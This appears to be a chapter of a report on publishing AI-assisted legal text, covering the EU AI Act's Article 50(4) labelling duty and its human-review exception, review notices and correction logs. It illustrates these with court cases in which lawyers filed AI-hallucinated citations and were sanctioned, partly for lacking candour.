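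### When the EU requires a label

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires organisations to disclose their use of AI when they generate or alter text with it and publish that text to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for the publication. It also does not apply where the law authorises the use of AI to detect or prosecute crime.

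In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) counts the administration of justice, fundamental rights and public services among matters of public interest. A public guide to discrimination claims would therefore very probably fall under Article 50(4), but a letter of advice to one client would not, because it is private correspondence. The Commission also treats a chatbot's news summary as unpublished if only the user who asked for it can see it. By the same reasoning, an answer like MyCity's to one business owner would fall outside Article 50(4), even if the chatbot gave thousands of owners similar answers. A different paragraph of Article 50 requires chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

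The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Publishers must label AI-generated text released on or after that date, even if it was generated earlier, unless the exception applies. Text they put online before then needs no label. The transition period for older AI systems, which runs until 2 December 2026, covers only the machine-readable marks that developers must add to AI output. Authorities can fine a publisher up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower amount.

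The European Commission (2026) said in a communication of 20 July 2026 that the guidelines would apply only on formal adoption, once the translations were ready. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers translations. The duty in the Act did not depend on their formal adoption.

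### Could a source check meet the exception?

A source check alone does not satisfy the conditions for the exception. The Act refers to "human review or editorial control", and the Commission's guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control requires a responsible editor or organisation that can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does so in practice. The guidelines expressly rule out automated review, purely formal checks, and approval by someone who has not engaged with the content.

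The table applies these definitions to the advice centre's page on discrimination deadlines. It assumes in every row that the centre accepts editorial responsibility.

| What happened before publication | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|
| Software confirmed every citation and quotation, and nobody read the page. | No. The review was automated. |
| A second AI system reviewed the page, and an editor corrected the grammar. | No. The guidelines give almost the same case as an example of inadequate review. |
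| An employee opened each source and found the quoted words, but did not consider whether the page stated the law correctly. | Probably not. The check was formal and did not examine the substance. |
| An employment lawyer examined the page and approved it, and an AI system then rewrote two paragraphs. | No. A substantive AI edit after approval voids the exception. |
| An employment lawyer examined the substance and approved the final version. | Yes. |

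The employee's case is less certain because the guidelines require the review to include at least fact-checking, and someone might argue that finding the quotations was fact-checking. But the page is wrong for many of its readers even though its 180-day quotation is accurate.

The rule about later edits fits the Minnesota trial, in which strong memos often got worse when students revised them with Gemini. A publisher who wants to polish a guide with AI should therefore do so before the lawyer reads it, or ask the lawyer to read it again afterward.

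These definitions don't prevent a lawyer from using software to find broken citations as part of the review. But the reviewer has to know the subject. A housing volunteer reviewing a page on job discrimination may lack the "relevant knowledge" the guidelines require, even if they read every word.

A guide that meets the exception needs no label, but it may still be wrong. A publisher that skips the review can comply by adding the label. Readers of an unlabelled guide can't tell whether a person wrote it, an expert reviewed an AI draft, or the publisher ignored the law. In the related code of practice, the label is intended to tell readers about the text's origin, not its trustworthiness.

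### What publishers have to document

That code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), appeared in June 2026. Signing it is voluntary, and the European Commission says that it creates no duties beyond those in the Act. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories that want to use the exception, such as an advice centre, commit to a written policy with at least two elements:

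- the name, role and contact details of the person or organisation with editorial responsibility
- an overview of the measures and staff assigned to make sure that review takes place before publication

Signatories must also publish contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility. The code does not require them to document each review, and they may choose whether to record what kind of review a text received or how AI contributed to it.

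This keeps the burden low for a small charity with hundreds of pages, but under the guidelines, having an editorial policy does not satisfy the exception. Someone must have reviewed the text in question. If an authority asks about one page from last March, a publisher that kept only the policy may be unable to show that anyone reviewed that page. According to the code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The publisher could answer the authority if it kept a one-line record for each page with the reviewer's name, the date and the version, which would take a minute to write.

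### What "reviewed by a lawyer" should tell readers

The AI Act does not require a publisher to tell readers about a review. Many readers would still benefit from a notice, but the phrase "reviewed by a lawyer" is too vague to help them. It could mean that an employment specialist worked through the whole page last week, or that a property lawyer from another state skimmed an earlier draft two years ago.

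A useful notice on the advice centre's page might read: "Ana Ruiz, an employment lawyer admitted in New York, read version 4 of this page in full on 14 September 2026. She checked the filing deadlines for private-sector workers in New York against Title VII and the EEOC's guidance. She did not check the section on federal employees." Ruiz is invented, but each detail in the notice helps readers judge whether they can rely on the page.

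Publishing a reviewer's name and field lets readers look her up and judge whether she was competent to review the page. A publisher may have reasons to withhold a volunteer's name, such as harassment or fear of liability. It could then state her qualifications and name the organisation responsible for the page, although readers would have to take the qualifications on trust.

The version number identifies the text Ruiz reviewed. If the centre changes the deadline in version 5, it should remove the notice or ask her to review the change. Otherwise, it will appear that she endorsed a sentence she has never seen. An edit from "must" to "may" also needs a new review, though correcting a typo does not.

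If the page names the jurisdiction that the review covered, a worker in another state can see that the review did not cover her deadline. This matters more online than in a law office because a search engine may send readers from anywhere to the same page. The centre should state this jurisdiction at the top, next to the deadline, since a reader in a hurry may never reach a notice at the bottom.

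Many websites print only the date of the last update, which can change when someone replaces a photograph. The review date has to be the day a competent person last compared the text with the law. Even then, a reader who sees "14 September 2026" can't tell whether the law changed on 1 October, so the publisher has to watch for changes. It can set a date for the next review and list events that would prompt an earlier one, such as an EEOC decision to replace the 45-day deadline for federal employees.

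Publishers are more likely to omit the statement of what Ruiz checked and did not check than any other part of the notice, because it draws attention to gaps. The statement also protects them, because a notice is a claim about the service, as DoNotPay's advertising was. A publisher that implies a full legal review when a lawyer checked only the citations risks misleading its readers.

In a notice for a chatbot, the publisher can honestly claim less. It could state that a named lawyer reviewed the guides the chatbot draws its answers from and, on a given date, tested the chatbot with 200 questions about New York law. It should also say that no lawyer has read the answer on the screen, and link to the reviewed guide so that the user can compare the two. The publisher should repeat the test whenever the developer changes the underlying model.

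## What a correction log records

Ana Ruiz's notice covers only version 4 of the advice centre's page. A worker who relied on version 3 may need to know whether it was wrong, what the centre changed, and whether the change affects her. The centre could answer her from a correction log, a dated record of each error found in a text. For each error, the log shows what was wrong, how it was found, what replaced it, who approved the change and whom the centre told.

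### Records that look similar

A version history, such as a word processor's, stores every change and its date. It would list the change from "180 days" to "300 days" alongside fifty changes to commas and headings, but it would not show the reason for the change or whether anyone phoned the client.

A prompt record contains what people asked an AI system and what it answered, which can help trace an error to its origin. In July 2025, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ordered a lawyer to hand over her firm's "AI-assisted research history" so the court could inspect it privately. She testified that she could not, because the lawyer who had produced the AI-generated citations was suspended from practice. Even a complete history would cover only the exchange with the AI system, not what a lawyer later corrected.

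An error belongs in a correction log once a person has confirmed it, whether or not software flagged it. An automated source check lists possible errors, many of which are false alarms, and it usually doesn't cover omissions.

An errata notice gives a court the corrected text of a filing, often with little explanation. After a lawyer in the Connecticut Supreme Court filed an errata sheet in February 2026, the court asked why it had been filed, what had caused the errors, and when and how the lawyer had learned of them. A correction log would already have recorded these answers. According to the lawyer's reply in *Kosel Equity, LLC v. Mark MacGregor, et al* (2026), the errors came to light through a brief from amici curiae, outsiders who submit arguments to help the court. Midwest Frontier AI's *The AI "Writing Help" Trap* quotes more of the reply, in which the lawyer described researching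 the brief in Lexis, then using ChatGPT to organise it and meet the word limit, without noticing that ChatGPT had changed the content.

### The fields of an entry

The table gives a complete entry for the 180-day memo, with the reason for each field. The details are invented. The worker lost her job in New York on 2 March 2026 and visited the centre on 18 September, 200 days later. A volunteer told her she was too late.

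| Field | Entry | Why the log needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Passage and version | Memo, version 1, 18 September 2026, first paragraph: "A worker must generally file a charge within 180 days, so this worker is too late." | Anyone with a copy can tell whether it contains the error. |
| Error type | Omission. The memo leaves out the 300-day deadline. | The centre can see which errors recur and direct its reviews at them. |
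| Severity | High. The worker could give up a claim she can still bring. | A wrong deadline calls for a phone call the same day, while a wrong page number can wait. |
| Source of the error | The AI system ended its quotation before the exception. The volunteer had not told it which state she worked in. | The remedy depends on the cause. Here the centre also needs to add the state to its intake form. |
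| Who or what found it | Ana Ruiz, on 21 September, by looking up the deadline on the EEOC's website. A source check on 18 September had flagged nothing. | The centre learns which checks catch which errors. |
| Replacement text | Version 2: "You are not too late. For a job in New York, the deadline is generally 300 days, which is 27 December 2026. File now, and no later than 28 October, because the state agency may be entitled to 60 days first." | Readers can compare the old and new wording. |
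| Authority for the replacement | 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-5(e)(1), read in full; the EEOC's guidance on time limits and its list of agencies, both read on 21 September; *EEOC v. Commercial Office Products* for the 60 days. | Another reviewer can test the correction, and knows which sources to reopen if the law changes. |
| Who approved it | Paul Adler, supervising employment lawyer, who read the sources and all of version 2 on 21 September. | A named person other than the writer has checked the new text. |
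| Who had relied on the old text | The worker. Nobody else received version 1. | A corrected file does not help someone who is still acting on the old copy. |
| When they learned of the change | Ruiz phoned the worker on 21 September and emailed her version 2. | A late warning can do as much harm as the error. |

The last two fields are the easiest to neglect because the text is already correct by the time somebody fills them in. If Ruiz had corrected the memo on 21 September but phoned only in November, the worker would have missed the 28 October date and might have lost her claim.

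A minor error needs a much shorter entry. For a wrong page number in a draft that nobody outside the centre has seen, one line would be enough, giving the old and new page numbers, the date and two sets of initials.

### Forty corrections to a bankruptcy filing

In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York law firm, had to publicly correct an emergency motion it had filed on 9 April (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The firm represented the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a company at the centre of an alleged fraud and human trafficking ring in Cambodia. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed the errors. Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, learned of them on Thursday 16 April, phoned Boies Schiller on Friday to thank them and apologise, and wrote to the judge on Saturday.

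Dietderich told the judge that the errors included AI hallucinations. Before using generative AI, the firm's lawyers must complete two training modules that teach them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm's manual also requires them to check all AI output independently. He wrote that these policies "were not followed", but did not explain how or by whom. The firm's general citation review also missed the errors, some of which appeared to come at least partly from manual work. The AI policies failed because people did not follow them, whereas the citation review apparently took place but did not work, so the two problems call for different remedies.

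The firm then reviewed all its other filings in the case. Dietderich reported that the only errors were clerical ones and a citation that confused a section of the Bankruptcy Code with a procedural rule, and that none came from AI. The firm promised the judge a corrected motion the same day, with a redline showing every change.

His letter ends with a schedule of corrections, arranged by document and paragraph. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40, about half of them in the motion. Many change a volume or page number. The firm had given the wrong pages for *In re BYJU's Alpha* in four paragraphs. In another paragraph, it replaced a supposed quotation about conduct that "obscured the disposition of estate assets" with different words from the same case.

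The schedule identifies each passage and gives the new text, so it covers the first and sixth fields of a log entry well. Together with the letter, it shows who found the errors in the motion and when the firm told the court. It does not classify the individual errors or give their causes, and Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* notes that the letter does not name the AI tool.

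These gaps make the corrections hard to interpret. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, reports that AI tools fabricated case citations and generated non-existent sources. That wording comes from the general definition of hallucinations in Dietderich's letter, and Dietderich did not specify which of these errors were in the motion. Above the Law mentions wrong pages, wrong volumes and quotations that do not appear in the cases.

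It is just as hard to tell from the schedule how serious each error was. Relying on the firm's advice, a witness originally stated that section 1517(d) of the Bankruptcy Code "ordinarily" imposes a 14-day delay before a recognition order takes effect. In the corrected version, a different rule "may" impose the delay. This correction changes both the source and the legal claim, but it appears in the same list as missing brackets and wrong page numbers.

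On 22 April the judge allowed the liquidators to begin gathering information in the United States despite the errors, according to Law360's *Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026).

### Court orders that disappeared from public view

In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists the errors in each ruling.

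On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case against the company CorMedix. The opinion misquoted the defendants, included quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions and stated that courts had denied motions to dismiss when they had granted them. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the state law and referred to four people who do not appear in the case.

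Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, asked both judges to explain. According to Neals (2025), a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the policy of the judge's chambers. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant". Each said that an early draft had gone onto the docket, the court's public list of filings, before the usual reviews. If so, the errors show little about how good those reviews were.

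Both judges removed the faulty text from public view. In the CorMedix case, the docket showed that Neals had removed an opinion. A footnote in his final opinion acknowledged that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft" but did not mention the false quotations or ChatGPT. In Mississippi, the docket showed that a new order had replaced the first on 23 July. The first order remained publicly available only because somebody had attached it as an exhibit to a later motion. The clerks' offices also keep copies of both withdrawn texts under their retention rules.

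Both judges said they removed the texts so that no one, including people without lawyers, would rely on a flawed ruling. That is a real risk, since a withdrawn opinion can still turn up in a search. But a court could prevent that reliance by printing "withdrawn" on every page and leaving the document on the docket. Grassley asked both judges to put the originals back on the docket, and Wingate refused.

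The committee called the replacement in Mississippi "backdated", while Wingate said the docket gave an accurate chronology and that no policy governed how to mark a corrected opinion. In August he had called the errors "clerical", and he later explained that he meant a failure to confirm information, not a mistake in the core reasoning or the result. Most readers would probably consider misquoting the law that a court is blocking more than a clerical error. If they could see the old text beside the new, they could judge for themselves how serious the errors were.

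Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases to the final draft. Neals has put in writing his ban on generative AI for research and drafting.

### How the US Supreme Court marks its revisions

The US Supreme Court has a longer history of changing its published texts. *(Non)Finality of Supreme Court Opinions* (2014), a law review article by Richard Lazarus of Harvard, gives examples from *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) onwards. The New York Times reported in 2014 that early copies of an opinion carried a warning that the court might revise it, but that the court almost never announced individual changes. ProPublica's *Legal Footnote* quotes Lazarus as saying that the text could change without notice for as long as five years after first publication.

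Most of the changes were trivial. In one, according to the ABA Journal, the court corrected a name from "Jill" to "Jane" in an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia. But the blog post *The (Non)Finality of Supreme Court Opinions* (Lazarus, 2014) recounts a more serious error. In a 2014 dissent, Scalia stated the opposite of what the Environmental Protection Agency had argued in an earlier case, although he had written the court's opinion in that case. He revised the dissent on the court's website overnight.

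The court changed its practice in October 2015, a year after Lazarus's article. *Court Plans to Highlight Revisions in Its Opinions* (Liptak, 2015) called this a major development. The court's website now dates each revision and highlights the changed passage. Moving the cursor over the passage shows both the old and the new text, according to the announcement in beSpacific's *Supreme Court to Highlight Revisions in Its Opinions*.

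The U.S. Supreme Court flagged seven revised decisions in the first year. Liptak (2016) reported in *Justices Show How Disclosing Revisions Offers (Confers?) Benefits* that the most extensive changes were to a ruling that struck down parts of a Texas abortion law. More recently, the court released *Louisiana v. Callais* on 29 April 2026 and revised it on 4 May, according to its *Opinions of the Court*.

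Marking a change matters most to people who already have a copy. Under the notice on the U.S. Supreme Court's *2016 Term Opinions of the Court*, the website's version prevailed over the printed pamphlet wherever the court had marked a revision. A lawyer who quoted the pamphlet accurately could therefore have quoted superseded words. The Oregon courts publish a list of opinions they have amended and advise readers to check it frequently.

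At first the marks did not appear in the final printed volumes. Since March 2023 the court has permanently noted revisions in those volumes for cases from the term that began in October 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court's Increased Revision Transparency Goes Unnoticed*.

This practice gives readers more information than the dockets in New Jersey and Mississippi did, because it keeps the original wording next to the correction. It still falls short of a correction log, since ProPublica found that the documents rarely explain how an error happened or how it was discovered. A court cannot know everyone who has relied on an opinion, so it has to mark corrections publicly rather than notify each person.

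### Why a correction needs its own review

W. Paul Wilkins, the Louisiana lawyer who asked Claude to fix quotations it had invented, had a law clerk review the first draft but filed the corrected one unreviewed. Judge Jerry Edwards said Wilkins had "blindly and solely trusted Claude to remedy the brief", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026).

Wilkins represented a man who tripped over a security cable in a Lowe's store. The brief asked the judge to exclude some of the store's evidence from the trial. In *Herbert Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, Edwards (2026) set out the errors he found in April. Two of the seven false quotations were close to the real text. The brief had "policy" where one judgment had "purpose", and "tortfeasor" where another had "defendant".

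Others were much worse. The brief cited *Tompkins v. Cyr* for the rule that an earlier jury award is irrelevant to a later accident. Edwards found nothing in the judgment about earlier awards or later accidents. The quoted words did not appear in it either, and the cited page was about sanctions.

Edwards's list does not show which of these errors were in the first draft and which Claude added while correcting it. If Wilkins had logged each of the clerk's findings with a replacement and an approver, he would have had to open the judgments to complete the entries. Edwards fined him $1,000 in May, and The Straits Times reports that he must also take a three-hour course. Wilkins promised that "a human with a law degree" would check every citation and quotation before filing.

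That check would fix the immediate problem, but a corrected citation can be accurate and still not support the argument. In *In re Troylond* (2026), a lawyer filed an AI-generated citation that led to no opinion. When the court demanded an explanation, she supplied what she said was the correct citation, but conceded that the case did not apply to her argument. An automated lookup might have passed the new citation anyway.

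These cases suggest that a correction needs its own review, because it is new text. The amount of review depends on what changed. The reviewer can check a new page number by opening the page, but a new quotation requires reading the passage and deciding whether it still supports the sentence. For a new deadline, the reviewer has to check everything that depends on it. If someone changes only "180" to "300" in the memo, the sentence still ends with "so this worker is too late", which is now wrong. The reviewer also has to look for the same mistake elsewhere, as the four wrong references to *BYJU's Alpha* show.

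Even careful corrections can introduce new errors, and the risk grows with the number of corrections. If each of 40 corrections independently has a 2% chance of introducing an error, the chance of at least one new error is about 55%.

An AI system should not silently rewrite the whole text to make a correction. Midwest Frontier AI recommends asking it for an itemised list of proposed changes, which a person can accept or reject one by one. Each accepted item can then go into the log. If the AI system has already rewritten the document, comparing the two versions shows what it changed but not a false quotation that it left alone. The reviewer therefore also has to check that every error on the original list is gone.

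## How correction logs support accountability, and their limits

An office's staff can learn what went wrong from a complete correction log, but they will not have to answer to anyone for it if nobody outside the office reads the log. Accountability means that a named person must explain their conduct to someone who can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. This definition follows Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who calls the second party the "forum". For a lawyer who files a brief, the forum is usually the judge. For the advice centre that wrongly told a dismissed worker she was too late, it could be a funder, a regulator or a court.

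### What a log can and cannot contribute

Suppose the worker complains to the centre's funder about the 180-day memo. The funder first needs to know who was responsible. The log names Ana Ruiz, who found the error, and Paul Adler, who approved the correction. It does not name the volunteer who gave the wrong advice or the manager who assigned that volunteer to an employment case. A log that supports accountability should name both, because naming only the volunteer would put the blame on the person with the least control over how the centre works.

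The rest of the entry helps the funder judge the centre's explanation, its correction and its warning to the worker. Ruiz recorded the cause of the error three days after the memo went out, when people could still remember what they had done. Later entries can show whether the centre learned from the error, for example if the same omission recurs after the centre changes its intake form.

The log cannot establish whether the centre behaved acceptably, because the centre's own staff write the entries and decide whether to call an error "high" or "clerical", the word Judge Wingate first used for the errors in his withdrawn order. Someone independent has to compare the entries with the documents and ask why that volunteer had the case. That person also needs some power over the centre, such as the funder's power to withhold money. If nobody with such power asks for the log, the centre is not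 accountable, however good its records are.

### A "typical" process and no record of the real one

Courts often ask lawyers to explain an error months after they filed it. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* (2026), New York lawyer Tricia Lindsay filed two briefs that cited numerous nonexistent cases. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein ordered her to give "a complete and detailed description" of how she had drafted them. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, which reprints much of the decision, she instead described her "typical" process, in which she compares case names, docket numbers and references with legal databases by hand. She never specifically swore that she had made those checks for these two briefs.

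Judge Gorenstein found that Lindsay could not have checked the citations manually, because checking any of the invented ones would have exposed it instantly. Lindsay acknowledged that eleven citations were inaccurate but could not explain where they came from. She first suggested typing errors, misread secondary sources and the limits of database searches as causes. Later she wrote that AI features in Lexis "may very well" have generated the citations, but gave no details. Gorenstein concluded that she had used an AI program and had not checked its output. He treated her failure to describe the drafting as one sign of bad faith and fined her $2,500.

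A record made at the time would have been easier to test than a description of what Lindsay usually does. An entry might state that she opened a named case on Lexis at 4:10 pm on 12 March and read two particular pages. A court could compare that entry with her Lexis search history.

Such a record would have helped Lindsay most before filing, when a blank line beside a citation would have shown her that she had not opened the case. It would not have given her a defence, since nobody can truthfully record having read a case that does not exist. A dishonest or hurried lawyer could still fill in the lines without reading anything, or complete them all afterwards. Software that dates each entry and keeps earlier versions makes it harder to disguise late entries.

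A correction log lists only the errors that somebody found, so it doesn't show everything the reviewers examined. An office also needs a check record, with one line for each source showing who opened it, when and where.

Lindsay also told the court that she had strengthened her review procedures. But two months after the first order to explain herself, she had filed an appeal brief with two more fabricated citations. Her opponent then identified eight suspect citations in objections she filed in October 2025, and Gorenstein agreed that some were completely fabricated. He ordered her to send his decision to her client and to the judge in every pending case where she appears. A private log could not have achieved this, because it took a judge to make her tell the people affected.

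### How candour affected the penalty

Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, describes a similar exchange in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. The court had found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a reply brief by the lawyer Heather Hersh, and asked her whether and how she had verified it. She said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges checked the case summaries in the free databases she named and found none of the suspect wording.

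Hersh admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly, and said it had just helped organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. She did not describe any steps to verify the brief's factual claims, so the court concluded that she had taken none. It fined her $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

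In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), two immigration lawyers tried to correct errors in their opening brief before the court mentioned them. The brief had cited two cases that do not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". Mike Singh Sethi, who had signed the brief, filed a motion that called these "typographical errors" and replaced them with the real cases *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. The real cases have different volume and page numbers and did not support the points the brief had cited the nonexistent cases for. The motion also changed "affidavits" in the brief to "corroboration", perhaps because *Lai* does not mention affidavits.

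At the hearing, Sethi's colleague William Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded a few minutes later that someone might have. It then emerged that someone without a law licence had written the brief and that no licensed lawyer had read the cases it cited. The Ninth Circuit fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. For two years, every filing from their firm must include a sworn statement on whether anyone used generative AI and, if so, which tool.

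The court said the discipline was this severe, including the suspension, because of the repeated lack of candour. It wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the motion had disclosed the use of AI and apologised for the failure to check. It also said that a lawyer who has filed a hallucination must notify the court and the opposing lawyer immediately, describe the kind of error, and disclose how it came about. Merely replacing the citation is not enough, because that does not correct the earlier claim that the cited case was real. A log entry would already contain most of the information the lawyer must disclose.

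A log could also have helped the firm find more errors. The same invented case, "Eduardo v. Garland", appeared with the same volume and page in a brief that Sethi had filed in another case. If the firm had logged the citation and searched its other briefs for it, it would have found the second copy without a court order.

These statements are better evidence of the effect of candour than the size of the fines is, because in them the judges explain their reasons. The lawyer in *Noland* expressed remorse and still had to pay $10,000, four times as much as Hersh. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a former federal prosecutor had knowingly submitted an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations. The court found that he lacked candour but limited the sanction to a public reprimand because of the professional consequences he had already suffered.

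The legal software company Clio goes further in *AI Hallucinations in Court*, claiming that courts are "far more lenient" with firms that own up promptly. Its main example is Sullivan & Cromwell's letter to the bankruptcy judge. The case of one large firm with a detailed list of corrections cannot show what would happen to a lawyer working alone, and firms that own up may also have made less serious errors.

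To report the source of an error honestly, a lawyer has to know what it was. In a Colorado defamation case, a court sanctioned the lawyer Christopher Kachouroff over a brief with nearly thirty defective citations. After the trial, he filed another brief that misdescribed a decision and attributed it to the wrong court. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026), he said that he had cite-checked the brief and did not know why the error occurred. The judge doubted that human error alone explained it and sanctioned him again. A record of the draft's sources and edits might have explained the error, although it could also have contradicted his account.

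### Why a low error count is ambiguous

A log with few entries can mean that the drafts were good or that nobody looked closely. Suppose two teams at a law firm each file briefs with 2,000 citations in total. One team logs 3 unsupported citations and the other logs 30. The check record shows that the first team opened the sources for only 100 of its citations, while the second opened them for all 2,000. The first team therefore found that 3% of the citations it checked were unsupported, compared with 1.5% for the second. If the first team chose its 100 citations at random, its drafts were probably worse, even though it logged fewer errors.

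A manager who rewards low counts would therefore encourage people to search less. Hospitals have had the same problem. In a 1996 study, the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson found that hospital units with better leadership had higher recorded rates of medication errors. She concluded that nurses there were probably more willing to report mistakes. Charlotin's count of court decisions has the same weakness.

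### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors remain in a text if they work separately and then compare their logs. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

If the first reviewer finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m errors appear in both logs, the estimated total is:

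N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

Suppose Ruiz finds 12 errors in a long guide to employment law, Adler finds 10, and 8 errors are on both lists. Adler found two-thirds of the 12 errors Ruiz found. If he also found two-thirds of all the errors in the guide, the total is about 15 (12 × 10 ÷ 8). Together they found 14 different errors (12 + 10 − 8), so about one remains. With numbers this small, two or three could easily remain even if the method's assumptions hold.

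The main assumption is that the reviews are independent, so Adler is no more likely to notice an error Ruiz found than one Ruiz missed. A shared checker can break this assumption. Suppose the guide contains 30 errors, the same software flags 15 of them for both reviewers, and Ruiz and Adler read only the flagged passages. Ruiz confirms 12 errors, Adler confirms 10, and 8 are the same. The formula still gives 15, which is the number of errors the software flagged. Since the reviewers have found 14 different errors, they would expect one more, when 16 remain.

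The estimate can also be too low when the reviewers use no software. Both will probably notice an invented case but may miss an exception in a statute that the guide never cites. Because the easy errors appear in both logs, the overlap makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are. Reviewers with the same training are especially likely to have the same gaps in their knowledge.

The estimate can instead be too high if Ruiz concentrates on the first half of the guide and Adler on the second, because they will find few of the same errors. If they have no errors in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. Both reviewers therefore have to read the whole text, log their findings before they talk, and remove false alarms. They also need to identify each passage precisely enough to tell whether two entries describe the same error.

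The method can indicate that a text needs more work. For example, if two reviewers each find ten errors and only two are the same, the estimated total is 50. The method provides much weaker evidence that a text is finished. If it estimates that only one error remains, a better test would be a review by a third person from another field who sees neither reviewer's log nor the software's flags.

### Privileged material and liability

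A detailed log contains information that clients expect their lawyers to keep secret. The entry on the 180-day memo, for example, includes the worker's dismissal date and the advice she received. In US law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications about legal advice, and a separate protection covers much of what lawyers prepare for litigation. A firm may weaken both protections by sharing its log with an outsider.

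The centre can solve most of this problem by keeping a restricted internal log and publishing a summary. The public version might read: "In September 2026 we found that a memo had omitted a longer filing deadline. We told the one client affected within three days and now ask every client which state they worked in." Readers learn about the error and its remedy but not about the worker's case. In a very small centre even the summary might identify her, so the centre could combine several months of entries into one.

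Readers of the summary have to trust the people who wrote it. An outside lawyer with a duty of confidentiality could compare a sample of summaries with the full entries and publish the result. If a court needs the details, it can inspect the log privately, as a Louisiana judge proposed to do with a law firm's AI research history.

Managers may also worry that the log will help a client sue, and it could, because an entry recording that an error was serious is useful evidence for the client. If the log records the same omission six times and the centre hasn't changed its intake form, that would be worse, because it would show that the centre knew about the problem.

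Lawyers still have a duty to deal with an error that is left out of the log. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481 advises that lawyers must tell a current client about a material error. Early correction may also prevent the loss that a client would sue over. When Ruiz phoned on day 203, the worker could still file her charge, and the entry shows that Ruiz warned her. Clio similarly advises lawyers to keep emails telling an opponent about suspect citations, because these may help them claim their fees.

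US evidence rules give firms only limited protection against having their correction logs used against them. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally prevents a party from using later improvements to prove negligence. It would probably cover the new question on the intake form, but it does not clearly cover a log entry that describes the error. A firm that deletes entries once it expects a lawsuit risks a separate penalty for destroying evidence. Firms should therefore set retention rules before a dispute arises and keep log entries factual, without guesses about who was careless.

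### Will people report their own errors?

An associate who logs her own mistake may fear that a partner will use it against her. If that fear keeps her from logging it, the log is incomplete, and the client may never hear about the error.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the US, has tried to reduce this fear through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, the US space agency, runs the system and removes identifying details from the reports it receives. The FAA generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

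People have sent the system well over a million reports, which shows that many will report when they have some protection. The number does not show how much the reports improved safety, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades. Having a reporting system is not enough. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Staff often did not realise that they should report an event.

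A law firm could adopt part of the aviation model by promising not to penalise junior lawyers who promptly report honest mistakes, and by giving them examples of what to report. The promise should not cover anyone who signed for sources they had not read, because it would then excuse the conduct that the log is meant to expose. The promise also would not bind a judge. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits said that lawyers might have received lesser sanctions if they had been candid. That is the closest courts come to offering such protection, and a lawyer cannot count on it.

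### When the log becomes paperwork

Correction logs can become useless paperwork, because a firm can fill one in without reading any source more carefully. Williams notes that the burden of complying with AI rules falls hardest on those least able to bear it. For example, New York's guidance tells legal aid programmes to track their own error rates. Williams also cites work that found AI governance largely lacks systems for audits and incident records, so a small programme has little to build on.

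The time a log takes depends on what the office records. If the advice centre found 60 wrong memos in a year and spent ten minutes on each entry, the log would take ten hours. An office that wrote a full entry for every misplaced comma could spend far longer and learn less. Someone also has to read the entries and be able to act on them, perhaps at a monthly meeting where each repeated error leads to a change or a written reason for not making one. If a log has not led to a change in any form, tool or deadline after a year, it is probably not worth keeping as it is.

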